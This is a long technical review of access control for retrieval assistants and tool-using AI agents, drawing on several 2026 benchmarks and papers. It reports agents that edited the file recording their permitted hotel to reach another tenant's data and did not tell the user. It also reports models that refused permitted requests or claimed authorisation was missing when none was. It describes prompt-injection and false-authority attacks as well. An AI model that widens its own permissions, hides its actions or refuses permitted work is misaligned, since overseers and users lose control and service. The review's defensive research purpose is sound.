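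False claims of authority also caused errors. One model resisted 70% of prompts such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this", and 87% after training on similar examples. The same model was more than 99% accurate on subjects forbidden to everyone, such as weapons, where refusals do not depend on the user's role.

Training also transfers poorly. Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on questions from Spider, and its F1 reached 0.93 on new Spider questions but only 0.66 on BIRD, a dataset it had not trained on. A company's permissions change whenever someone joins or leaves a project, but Almheiri and colleagues did not test their models with roles that changed after training or with retrieved documents.

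### Changing the model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states for the same question and document with and without a description of the reader's permissions. Most of the difference lay along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, where each hidden state has 3,584 numbers, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation.

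Their method, Permit, adjusts the hidden state h along such directions while the model is writing:

h′ = h + α Rᵀ(ψ(Rh) − Rh)

The matrix R extracts the part of h that relates to permissions. The function ψ is a small adjustment learned separately for each permission level, and α sets its strength. The matrix Rᵀ converts the change back to the full hidden state. In the more successful of two versions, ψ multiplies its input by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. The original model does not change.

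The researchers tested Permit using about 16,000 hospital documents and four roles, including medical practitioner and accountant. Each role had four permission levels that determined which details of a record the model could reveal. They compared Permit with a model that had no rules, a model with rules in its prompt, and a method from ControlNet, the RAG firewall of Yao and colleagues. They measured the leakage rate as the share of answers that revealed restricted information, and answer quality as an F1 score for giving the permitted facts correctly.

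| Method | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | Answer quality | Leakage, Qwen2.5-7B | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| Permit | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

Permit leaked far less than rules written in the prompt, with little or no loss of quality. It also leaked less when the question included an attempt to override the rules, such as a claim of administrator privileges. On Llama 3.1, 1.0% of answers leaked under these attacks with Permit, compared with 14.0% with rules in the prompt.

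This is the strongest result for any of the four designs, and it is useful because two people may be entitled to see different details of the same record. But Permit requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models do not normally give their customers. It also requires training examples for each permission level, and something outside the model has to supply the right level for each request. The hospital test had 16 combinations of role and level, while a company's ACLs can list a different set of people for every document.

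The restricted text is still in the prompt, so any failure can reveal it. If the 2.5% rate applied to the company's 10 forbidden questions a day, the assistant would leak something about once every four days. Sun and colleagues do not formally guarantee security, and they warn that attackers who adapt might succeed more often. They recommend adding Permit to existing access control rather than replacing it.

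### Refusing people who have permission

A model can also make the opposite mistake and refuse the personnel manager who wrote the memo. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, measured both kinds of failure in AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and file storage.

The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios set in an invented consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair contain the same request and documents, but the agent should carry out the request in one and refuse it in the other. In one pair, a memo asks for a client's contact list to be sent to a named colleague. A verified member of staff wrote the memo in one scenario, and an unverified outsider in the other. Other pairs differ in whether the person has permission for the action.

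A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero. Siu and colleagues tested ten models, giving them different amounts of information about authorisation. They also calculated what would happen if software blocked every forbidden action. The percentages below are averages across the ten models.

| What the system provides | Both halves correct | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests refused |
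|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisation information | 5.8% | 61% | 40% |
| Verified source of each document | 20.1% | 63% | 54% |
| List of permissions | 45.9% | 61% | 83% |
| Source and permissions | 49.3% | 63% | 86% |
| Source, permissions and software blocking | 62.9% | 63% | 100% |

Without authorisation information, the model cannot distinguish the two halves, so the 5.8% reflects random variation in its behaviour. Four related agent systems examined in the study leave models in roughly this position, because none of them gives the model a list of the user's permissions.

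Supplying the information more than doubled the share of forbidden requests that the models refused, but it hardly changed the share of permitted requests they completed. Blocking forbidden actions in software could not change that share either, because the software cannot make a model send a permitted file that the model has declined to send. The score with blocking therefore equals the share of permitted requests completed, about 63%.

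The researchers examined 500 failures on permitted requests. In 22% of them the model refused because the material was sensitive, explaining for example that "this is HR data", and gave no reason related to authorisation. In another 12% it claimed that some authorisation was missing when the system had not indicated this. The personnel manager could get the same refusal when asking about severance. Some failures were due more to the test, which stopped after five turns. Excluding the runs that reached this limit raises the completion rate with full information from 63% to 67%.

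Individual models varied widely around the average. With full information, GPT-5.4 and three others refused 98 to 100% of forbidden requests but completed only 33 to 61% of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of permitted requests but refused only 32% of forbidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, at 64.4% of pairs. All ten models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

Once software blocks forbidden actions, telling the model about permissions adds little on average. Without that information, the models completed 61% of permitted requests, so blocking alone would have scored 61%, compared with 63% for both together. Some models benefit much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 32% of permitted requests without the information and 60% with it.

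A late block can also leave a person without a useful answer. Fei and Yang describe a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most revenue per employee. The model writes a query that uses confidential staff records, and the database rejects it. This protects the records, but the analyst gets an error instead of a clear refusal or an answer from the sales figures they are allowed to use. Restricting the company's search to permitted text before the model writes avoids some of this trouble.

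### Reading before checking

A refusal can be correct and still come too late. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), another benchmark from November, illustrates this with an agent that pays invoices. An employee asks the agent to pay a new recipient. Company policy allows the agent to open the recipient's confidential bank record only after someone has verified the recipient.

An agent that checks the policy first finds that verification has failed and refuses without opening the bank record. An agent that fetches the policy and the record together also refuses, and the employee gets the same reply. But it has already opened a record it was not authorized to open, and the bank details are now in its context, where they could affect a later answer or end up in a log.

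DeputyBench has 100 tasks, each in an authorised and an unauthorised version. The request is almost always identical in both, and the fact that determines whether it is authorised is in the company's records. To pass, an agent must complete the work in the authorised version and take no forbidden action in the unauthorised one. Opening protected records counts as a forbidden action.

Zhao and Lin tested 11 model configurations, including some of the newest available. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the pairs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%. The two failed in different ways. Neon opened protected records too early in 34% of the unauthorised versions, though it then always refused the forbidden action. Astra seldom opened records too early, but it explicitly refused or put off 32% of authorised requests.

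Across all models, 78.3% of the violations in unauthorised versions were premature reads. Another 12.4% were changes or disclosures made before the agent had enough evidence, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions after it had found the evidence. The proportions depend on the choice of tasks, since 42 of the 100 restricted what the agent could read. The researchers also used trial runs to select difficult tasks, so the scores do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary work.

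A separate experiment tested whether the models failed to understand the rules or failed to think of them in time. The researchers wrote new tasks and finalized them before running any model. For 12 tasks that restricted reading, they gave the agent a short checklist that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, without indicating whether those conditions held. The four models' success rates, which had ranged from 31% to 86%, rose to between 97% and 100%. These models could apply the rules once they were reminded to check them.

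The checklist takes little effort to write, and a company that uses agents should probably have one. But someone has to know in advance which checks a task requires. If a check is a simple lookup, such as whether a recipient has passed verification, software can perform it automatically before releasing the record.

A RAG assistant that searches everything has less opportunity to check permissions than the invoice agent, which could choose to check the policy first. In the company's assistant, the search puts the memo into the prompt before the model makes any decision, so the forbidden read has already happened even if the model's refusal reveals nothing.

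### Rules that no access list records

The best argument for using a model's judgement is that some rules depend on facts that an ACL does not contain. Suppose a personnel manager may read an employee's medical note to arrange sick leave, but not to decide whom to make redundant. The person and the document are the same in both cases, so the ACL allows both or neither. The rule depends on the manager's purpose, which may be apparent only from the conversation.

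Consent and delegation raise similar problems. An employee may have agreed by email to let a colleague see their file for one task. Zhao and Lin call such decisions contextual authorisation, because the same request can be permitted in one situation and forbidden in another. In their benchmark, 21 of the 100 tasks depend on whether a person has consented, 15 on whether an existing authorisation covers the action, and 13 on whether someone may act for another person.

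Attribute-based rules can cover some of these cases. A system could record each consent as a label on the file and require the manager to state a purpose before opening it. But somebody has to turn the email into a label, and the software cannot easily check whether the manager's questions fit the stated purpose. A language model can compare the two, and might detect that a manager who opened the note to arrange sick leave is now asking which team members are ill most often.

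The model can still be wrong, and the manager can lie about the purpose. The harm from a mistake depends on what else restricts access. If the search returns only documents that the manager may read, a wrong decision lets a person with access to the note misuse it. If the model is the only control, a wrong decision can show the note to the engineer.

Zhao and Lin, writing about their own benchmark, also treat an agent's judgement as one layer of defence alongside technical enforcement, "not as a substitute for it". For the medical note, this means that software first limits the search to what the manager may read. The model can then refuse a use that the rules forbid, but it cannot add anyone to the list of people allowed to read the note.

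## Establishing who is asking and carrying that identity through

To limit a search to what the engineer is allowed to read, the search service needs reliable information about who is asking. The engineer proves their identity at sign-in, but the search runs later, often on another machine and at the request of another program. Along the way, the system can lose the engineer's identity or replace it with a different one.

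### From sign-in to search

The company's identity provider, the service that handles sign-in for all its applications, checks the engineer's password and perhaps a code on their phone. It then issues a token, a short piece of text containing statements called claims. The engineer's token might contain these:

| Claim | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (sub) | engineer-2417 | The person the token describes |
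| Issuer (iss) | The company's identity provider | The service that created the token |
| Audience (aud) | The assistant | The service that should accept it |
| Expiry (exp) | 10:30 today | When services must start rejecting it |
| Scope | Search | The kinds of action it allows |

The provider signs the token with a private key, and other services verify the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes "engineer-2417" in the token to the personnel manager's identifier, the signature no longer matches.

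A service that receives the token must also check the issuer, audience and expiry. The audience check prevents a token for the room-booking system from being accepted by the document search. Most of these tokens work for whoever holds them, so a stolen token is useful until it expires.

Because ACLs can name groups, the search service also needs a list of the engineer's groups. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's commercial search service, the application sends the user's token with each query. The service reads the user's identifier from the token and looks up their groups in the company directory. The application also needs its own permission to query the index, which is separate from the user's right to see each document.

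### How a signed-in engineer gets the memo

The assistant becomes a confused deputy if it checks the engineer's token but then searches under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The index checks the assistant's permissions instead of the engineer's and returns the memo. The index's log records only that the assistant read the memo, so an investigator can't use it to find out who asked the question.

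The software that builds the index needs broad access because it must read every document. When an engineer asks a question, the company can instead use delegated access, in which the assistant makes each request on the engineer's behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes a procedure for this in OAuth, a widely used standard for giving applications limited access.

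1. The assistant sends the engineer's token to an authorisation server, the service that issues access tokens. It names the search service as the one it wants to call, and can include a token that identifies itself.
2. The server verifies the tokens and decides whether the assistant may act for the engineer.
3. It issues a new token for the search service, which can have a narrower scope and a short life. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.
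4. The search service validates the new token and searches with the engineer's permissions.

The new token can support either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it identifies only the engineer, so the search service can't distinguish the assistant from the engineer. Under delegation, it identifies the engineer as the subject and the assistant as the actor.

| Access method | Identity the index receives | Chunks within reach | Name in the log |
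|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | The assistant | 100,000 | The assistant |
| Impersonation | The engineer | 2,000 | The engineer |
| Delegation | The engineer, with the assistant acting for them | 2,000 at most | Both |

Delegation suits the company better because its log shows whether the engineer opened a file or the assistant fetched it for them. But token exchange only delivers the engineer's identity, and if a developer forgets to use that identity in the search, the index will still return the memo.

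### Why the model must not supply the identity

A model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and the values to pass to it, called arguments. If the company's search tool took a user identifier as an argument, the engineer could ask the assistant to search as the head of personnel. An instruction hidden in a retrieved document could do the same. The tool should accept only the question from the model, and the application should add the identity from the verified token.

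Checking an identifier after the model has written it can still leave too much within reach. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, studied this problem in hotel-management software that stores many hotels' data in a shared database. Each hotel is a tenant, and some users manage several. A conventional tool takes a hotel identifier and checks that the user has access to that hotel. When ordinary code chooses the identifier, an attacker has to change the code or steal a credential to change the choice. When a model chooses it, text in the prompt may be enough. For a user p with access to the set of tenants E(p), a manipulated model can reach

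Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every t in E(p)

Here Rows(t) is the data belonging to tenant t. Someone who manages 20 hotels and is working on one of them therefore exposes all 20. Baig and colleagues call the model a stochastic deputy, meaning a confused deputy whose choices can vary even when its input does not. Their design has five isolation properties:

- No tool argument can select a tenant outside the user's permissions. If a user has several tenants, a separate tool lists only those, and the server checks the choice.
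- The user's permitted tenants come only from a token with a verified signature.
- Software below the tools adds the tenant filter to every query.
- The filter covers every table that a query draws on.
- A single function masks contact details and other personal data in all results.

Adding the tenant filter in one place matters because developers forget to include it. With n tools and m tables, there are up to n × m places to omit it, or 1,200 for 30 tools and 40 tables. An omission causes no error message, and the query returns other tenants' data.

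Filtering only the main table is a similar mistake, because a booking at one hotel may point to a guest record that another hotel created. In the database Baig and colleagues examined, about two-fifths of the links between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. For one link, 15.72% of rows crossed one, and every crossing record the researchers inspected contained a name and telephone number.

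#### Two places to enforce the filter

In the stronger of the paper's two designs, the database enforces the filter. The application's account can read filtered views of the data but not the underlying tables, so a query made directly to the tables fails.

The other design sends all queries through one module in the application, which always adds the filter and returns an error if a developer passes it a raw query. However, the database account can still read every tenant's data, so code that bypasses the module is unrestricted. The hotel company used this design in production because it required no changes to the database. The researchers tested the stronger design's refusals only on a local copy.

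The stronger design was also faster in the speed tests. For a user with 20 tenants, a query took about 1.5 seconds through filtered views and 10.1 seconds through the module. Much of the difference came from a missing database index, so other systems may not have the same gap.

#### What the models did

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. The user had access to three hotels but was working on one. In 130 trials, the user asked for another hotel's figures and gave a plausible reason, such as comparing properties.

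| Tool design | Trials | Tried to read the other hotel's data | Obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel identifier as an argument | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| The same, with an instruction to stay within one hotel | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | At least 24 | 12 |

The conventional tool allowed every attempt because the user had access to the other hotel. Whether that counts as a leak depends on the task, since a manager might have a good reason to compare two hotels. The tool had no information about which hotel the user was supposed to be working on.

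The instruction worked in all 33 trials, but the researchers tested it only on Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. The GPT-5.6 models had declined the request even without it, so the useful comparison is Claude, which complied in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none of the 18 with it.

The test stored the user's permitted hotel in an ordinary file, and the agents had a command line that could change files. In five of the 12 disclosures in the last row, the agent created a new file naming the other hotel, and in the other seven it edited the existing file. None of the 12 came from a tool call that named another hotel. The agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 cases and GPT-5.4-mini in one, and it never told the user what it had done.

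Removing the argument helps only if the agent can't change its permissions some other way. The production system uses signed tokens, which an agent can't forge without the identity provider's private key.

Other trials used blatant attacks, such as a fake system command or an instruction hidden in a guest's note. With the conventional tool, 46 of 132 trials leaked. None of the 108 trials with the other two designs leaked, but this is weak evidence for those designs because all 108 used Claude or GPT-5.6 models, which had also resisted these attacks with the conventional tool. A better reason to remove the hotel argument is that the model then can't request another hotel through the tool.

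The production design gives a user access to every hotel they are authorized for, even when they are working on only one. A company that wants to restrict access to the current hotel must set that limit in the session, outside the model's control.

### Passing authority to tools and other agents

An assistant may call several tools or give part of a task to another agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace authority from the user through the organisation running the system, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool. They argue that the tool needs to establish both that the credential is valid and that the right person authorised this action for this task.

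Authority should therefore shrink, or at least never grow, at each handover. If the engineer asks for a comparison of two test reports, the assistant could give a sub-agent access to those reports for five minutes. The sub-agent doesn't need the other design notes, even though the engineer is allowed to read them.

OAuth tokens can record a chain of delegation by nesting one actor inside another. Under the rules of Jones and colleagues, only the subject, the token's other main claims and the current actor count towards an access decision, while earlier actors are included for information. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April 2026 proposal by McGuinness, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent these relationships across token types.

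#### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Its current authorization rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from July. If a tool server uses these rules, the application must send an access token with every web request, and the server must reject tokens meant for other services. The server returns a 401 error if a token is invalid or expired. If a valid token lacks the necessary scope, the server should return a 403 error that names the missing scope, and the application can then request a new token.

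Tool servers often call further services, such as a file store. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from forwarding the token it received, so the server needs a separate token for the file store. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, forwarding can make the file store's logs show the wrong source and lets callers bypass controls on the tool server. The same guidance advises servers to tie each identifier for saved work, such as an unfinished task, to the user in the verified token, because having the identifier doesn't prove who someone is.

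These rules leave gaps. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and tools that run locally and exchange text directly with the application take their credentials from the computer's environment instead. If every employee's computer holds the same powerful key, the service-account problem returns. A broad scope such as "files:read" also permits reading files without specifying which ones, so the tool must still check the engineer's permissions for each document.

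Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that lets a company decide centrally who may use which tools. After the engineer signs in, the application asks the company's identity provider for a signed grant for a particular tool server. The provider checks its policy, which can include the engineer's groups. If the policy allows access, the provider issues the grant, and the application exchanges it for an access token for that server. Otherwise, the application gets no token.

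#### AgentCap

A capability is an unforgeable permission for a specific action on a specific resource. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses capabilities to control each tool call. The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose. A policy engine outside the model checks the proposal and, if it passes, issues a short-lived signed token. A gateway checks the token before running the tool.

In one banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. The agent must already have permission to check the balance. The recipient must also appear in trusted text, such as the user's request, so an account number found only in a retrieved document is rejected.

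An agent can pass a capability to another agent under these conditions:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The letters stand for the action, resource, number of calls allowed, expiry time and number of further handovers allowed. Primed letters describe the new capability. The action and resource stay the same, so an agent with access to a whole folder can't use this rule to pass on access to just two reports. The original capability therefore has to be narrow enough to pass on with the same action and resource.

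Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt injection attacks. Attack success is the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Model and test | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
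| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

When there were no attacks, AgentCap lowered the task completion rate by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points because it blocked some legitimate calls. It added a negligible delay of less than 0.2 milliseconds per operation.

The researchers wrote the policies from the test's tool descriptions and user tasks before running it, but a company can't list its employees' tasks so completely. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o exploited arguments or data fields that the policy had failed to protect. Others sought only a misleading written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Similarly, a capability to search the whole index would let the assistant retrieve the memo and reveal it in an answer, so the search capability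 must match the engineer's permissions.

### Where identity goes wrong

#### Forged, missing or misread claims

A service should refuse any request whose claims it can't verify. Baig and colleagues sent their production server seven kinds of bad request, including ones with no token, an expired token, an unsigned token and a token altered to cover more hotels. The server refused them all. They did not send a valid token, so this test alone can't rule out that the server refuses every request.

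Software can misread a genuine identity claim. During development, one system accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, in group names. Groups that looked different to an administrator could therefore give access to the same tenant. The corrected version accepts only the digits 0 to 9. If a user has no permitted tenants, leaving out the tenant condition would return every tenant's data, so the system adds a condition that is always false and the query returns nothing.

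#### Stale group membership

Suppose an employee's token, issued at 10:00, lists their groups and lasts an hour. If they leave the restructuring project at 10:01, they can keep reading the memo for 59 minutes. If the search service instead looks up groups itself and saves each result for 15 minutes, they lose access within 15 minutes. Looking up groups afresh for every search avoids that delay but adds a request each time.

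Under the MCP extension, removing access at the identity provider is meant to take effect immediately, but it may not cancel tokens that servers already accept. Jones and colleagues note that cancelling an original token doesn't automatically cancel one obtained in exchange for it. Short expiry times limit how long the remaining tokens can be used.

#### Credentials and connections that carry too much

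An agent working for a personnel manager might have access to every document the manager can read, even when its task is to summarise the staff handbook. If an injected instruction takes over the agent, it can use that access to retrieve any of those documents. Giving the agent a separate, narrower access token for each task reduces this risk.

Applications often reuse open database connections, which can also leave one user's permissions in place for the next. The engineer could then get the personnel manager's search results even though every token was correct. Baig and colleagues prevented this by opening a new connection for each request, which took 638 milliseconds over their network, about 21 times as long as a typical query. They now suggest reusing connections and resetting the identity for each request, though a faulty reset would bring back the leak.

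#### Jobs that run when nobody is signed in

The company might have the assistant email everyone a weekly summary of new documents. The job runs at three in the morning, when there is no current sign-in to pass along, so a developer may have it use the service account. The engineer then receives the severance terms by email without having asked a question.

In OAuth, an authorisation server can issue a refresh token, which lets an application obtain new access tokens after the user has left. The company can then run the job separately for each recipient and check that person's permissions when it runs. A single summary for several people should draw only on documents that all of them may read. The engineer and the personnel manager could both receive a summary of changes to the handbook, but it would have to leave out the memo.

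## Recording who may read each document

A verified identity is useful only if the search can compare it with a record of who may read each chunk. That record usually comes from another system. The invented company keeps its restructuring memo and the memo's ACL in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, so the indexing software must copy the ACL into the assistant's index along with the text.

### From the file store to the chunk

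Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how one team carried permissions into an index for a customer with highly sensitive files. For each document, the indexing program does the following:

1. It asks SharePoint which users and groups have access.
2. It works out inheritance. A file normally takes its permissions from its folder, the folder from its library and the library from its site, unless someone has set different permissions lower down. The index has no such hierarchy, so the program calculates a final list for each file.
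3. It records people and groups by their permanent identifiers in the company directory, because names and email addresses change.
4. It stores those identifiers with every chunk of the document.

The search then returns a chunk only if its lists include the engineer or one of the engineer's groups. The team also limited the indexing program to sites that an administrator had approved individually, so someone who stole the program's credentials could not read every site in the company.

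Azure AI Search can do most of this automatically, though Microsoft still labels the feature a preview. Microsoft warns that every chunk must carry the ACL fields, because the filter checks each chunk separately. If the permission check itself fails, the service returns an error instead of partly filtered results, according to Microsoft's guide to queries. Some earlier versions returned every document when an application supplied its own key but no user token. Since November 2025, a query without a user token returns only public documents.

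Copying can lose part of the original policy. The SharePoint feature ignores sharing links that work for anyone or for the whole company, so people who rely on those links may find less through the assistant than in SharePoint. It also ignores SharePoint's information management policies on user access. If one of those policies blocks a reader whom the ACL allows, the index could still return the file. The service supports up to 1,000 ACL entries per SharePoint file and may not enforce any beyond that, which is one reason to grant access to groups instead of individuals.

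### One policy in three models

Suppose the company lets people working on the restructuring read the restructuring files. It can record this policy by role, attribute or relationship.

| Model | What the company records | Why the engineer can't read the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A "restructuring staff" role, who holds it, and its right to read the files | The engineer doesn't hold the role |
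| Attribute | A project label on each employee and file, and a rule that the labels must match | The engineer's label is "product design" and the memo's is "restructuring" |
| Relationship | Who belongs to the project, which folder its members may view, and which files are in that folder | No chain of links connects the engineer to the memo |

As OWASP warns, the number of roles can grow when a policy becomes more specific. If each personnel officer may see only the files about staff in their own office, a role-based system needs a new role for every office. An attribute-based system needs one more condition in its rule, and a relationship-based system needs a link between each officer and an office.

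Checking only a reader's role can allow far too much access. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, tested a permission check on an invented clinic with 24 people and 105 documents, which makes 2,520 possible requests. To read a sensitive record, a person needed both the right job and a link to the patient or employee concerned. The policy permitted 259 requests. A check on roles alone would have wrongly allowed another 367, from people who had the right job but no such link.

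A company can combine the models. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that a relationship-based system can represent roles as groups and express many attribute rules as conditions on a link.

### Permissions as chains of links

The best-known relationship-based system is Google's Zanzibar, which holds permissions for services including Drive, Calendar and YouTube. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, report that it handled millions of checks per second and answered 95% of them within 10 milliseconds. Each record has the form

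object # relation @ user

The last part can name one person or a set of people defined by other records, such as the members of a group. General rules derive further permissions. For example, a rule can let everyone who may view a folder also view the documents in it.

OpenFGA is an open-source system based on Zanzibar. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* gives a sample model for documents in folders, with this rule for who may view a document:

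`define viewer: [user] or owner or viewer from folder`

A person may view a document if someone has shared it with them directly, if they own it, or if they may view its folder. With a group added to the model, the company could store these records:

| Who or what | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | member | Restructuring project |
| Members of the restructuring project | viewer | Restructuring folder |
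| Restructuring folder | folder | Severance memo |

When the finance director asks about severance, OpenFGA finds no direct grant on the memo. It then follows the links from the memo to its folder and from the folder to the project, and finds the director among the project's members. The same search finds no match for the engineer, so OpenFGA returns a denial.

With this structure, many permission changes require few updates. Suppose the folder holds 150 documents, each cut into 20 chunks, for a total of 3,000. The table compares the relationship records with an index that stores permitted users and groups on every chunk.

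| Change | Relationship records changed | Chunks changed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone joins or leaves the project | 1 | 0 |
| A lawyer gets access to the memo | 1 | 20 |
| A lawyer gets access to the whole folder | 1 | 3,000 |
| Someone moves the memo to another folder | 2: one removed, one added | 20 |

The chunks don't need updating after the first change because they record the project group. If the indexing program had listed each member separately, it would have to update 3,000 chunks whenever someone joined or left the group.

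Another option is to store a folder identifier on each chunk and look up which folders the reader may view. OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* suggests this as a way to narrow large searches. The company could then give the lawyer access to the folder without updating any chunks, but it would need a separate way to handle documents shared individually.

### How long a removed reader keeps access

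A copied ACL goes out of date when someone changes the original. Suppose the company copies permissions every six hours, including at noon and 18:00, and removes an employee from the memo's ACL at 12:01. SharePoint will block that employee from opening the memo, but the assistant can still use it to answer the employee's questions until 18:00.

If T is the time between copies and r is the time from reading an ACL to updating the index, then

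longest delay ≈ T + r

average delay ≈ T/2 + r

The average delay assumes that removals are equally likely at any moment. It is three hours when copies are made every six hours and r is negligible. A failed run delays any pending removal by another six hours.

In Azure AI Search, the delay also depends on where the administrator removes the person.

| Person removed from | When the search stops returning the memo |
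|---|---|
| A group named in the memo's ACL | At a later search, when the service looks up the person's groups |
| The memo's own ACL | After the next successful indexing run |
| The folder's ACL, which the memo inherits | After someone requests a refresh of permissions or re-indexes the memo |

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about when changes to group membership take effect. The guide to queries describes a lookup at query time, but the overview of document-level access lists group membership among the changes that must first reach the index. A company should test which behavior applies before relying on it.

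Changes to a folder are the most dangerous of these, because administrators often manage access by folder. They might expect a removal of access to take effect within six hours, but it could take weeks. A permissions refresh followed by an indexing run corrects the copied ACLs. For changes that ordinary runs do detect, the team that built the SharePoint design recommends running the copy more often for sensitive content or having SharePoint trigger it when permissions change. The team's customer accepted a limited delay.

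Old permissions can also expose text written after someone loses access to a document, which Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose the company revokes an employee's access to the memo at 12:05 and adds a list of redundancies to it at 12:30. If the company copies text every hour but permissions only every six hours, the employee can get the list through the assistant from 13:00.

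Zanzibar prevents this with a token that encodes a timestamp. The application stores the token with each version of a document, and later checks must use permissions at least as recent as the timestamp. Azure's indexer avoids the problem in this example because it recalculates a document's ACL when the document's content changes.

### Copied permissions and live checks

The assistant can instead ask a permission service during each search, though the answers can still be slightly out of date. OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes* explains that the default setting uses a cache, a temporary store of earlier results, when possible. A stricter setting reads the database every time. In the hosted service described in Auth0's *Query Consistency Modes*, two caches last 10 seconds each, so a deleted permission can still work for up to 20 seconds.

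Live checks have drawbacks. Pang and colleagues note that serving search results often takes tens to hundreds of checks. The assistant also depends on the permission service for every question, and must refuse everyone if that service fails.

A live check is also only as current as the records it reads. Under OpenFGA's guide, a company whose documents are in SharePoint copies their permissions into OpenFGA and keeps the two in sync. The check is then live, but the copied permissions may be hours old. Microsoft recommends leaving the content in SharePoint and searching it there, so that SharePoint applies its own permissions, sharing links and sensitivity labels. Microsoft charges separately for this service.

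OpenFGA also describes combining the two methods, so that the company narrows the search with copied permissions and then checks each result live. The live check catches revoked permissions that the copy still lists. It can't help someone who has just gained access, because the search has already excluded the document, but this only delays a permitted reader until the copy is updated.

A related experiment shows why an instruction to the model is a poor substitute for either check. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agent memory systems containing withdrawn facts. Agents took unsafe actions in 43.1% of cases without a defence, 37.2% with an instruction to disregard outdated facts, and 18.1% with an output filter given the withdrawn text for comparison. With a filter on the stored records, they took none in 1,620 cases. The instruction did little because nothing in the retrieved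 text showed which facts were out of date. The memo's text likewise stays the same when the company revokes someone's permission to read it.

### Can a model write the permissions?

Many companies have old files with no useful ACL. A language model could read each file and propose who should have access. Ordinary software would then enforce the result, so the model would decide once per file instead of during every conversation.

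Thornton and colleagues tested this on their clinic documents. Their software correctly enforced the researchers' own labels in all 2,520 requests, so any error in the next step had to come from the labels. They then had six models, in seven configurations, write new labels. The models assigned the right sensitivity category to 78–86% of documents, but the lowest score for reproducing the list of permitted roles was 23%.

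The models were also inconsistent. When each configuration labeled the same documents five times with an identical request, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration. In a separate test on 214 disclosures from court cases about US health privacy law, the most accurate configuration judged 87.8% correctly but allowed 11 of the 20 that the law prohibited.

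The gap between the two kinds of label exists because a memo about severance, for example, contains plenty of evidence that it is sensitive but may contain none about which executives are on the project. The company could use a model to flag sensitive files that lack restrictions, and have the person responsible for each file set its ACL.

### Documents that mix open and restricted passages

Suppose a planning report contains 19 chunks about new laboratories and one about job cuts. If one ACL covers the whole report, the engineer can read either all 20 chunks, including the one about job cuts, or none of them.

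The simplest remedy is to split the report, moving the paragraph on job cuts to a separate file with its own ACL. The company could also keep one file and give each passage its own permissions. The software that cuts the text must then keep each chunk within one passage. Many systems make neighbouring chunks overlap, which could copy a restricted sentence into an open chunk. A summary of the whole report would need the stricter permissions too.

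Someone still has to find and mark the passages. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contextual Candour* that marking them is impractical across millions of documents, so they train a model to read everything and adjust the detail of its answer to the user's role. Their models disclosed an appropriate amount in 53–90% of cases, compared with 7–51% for the alternatives they tested. Even in the best result, one answer in ten failed to meet this standard, and the restricted text was in the prompt every time. Training also required sensitivity labels on the separate parts of each record, though the finished model doesn't need them.

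#### Redaction before the prompt

Another approach removes restricted details after the search but before the answering model receives the text. Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, let an administrator write rules in ordinary language, such as "hide the names of patients". The system works in four steps:

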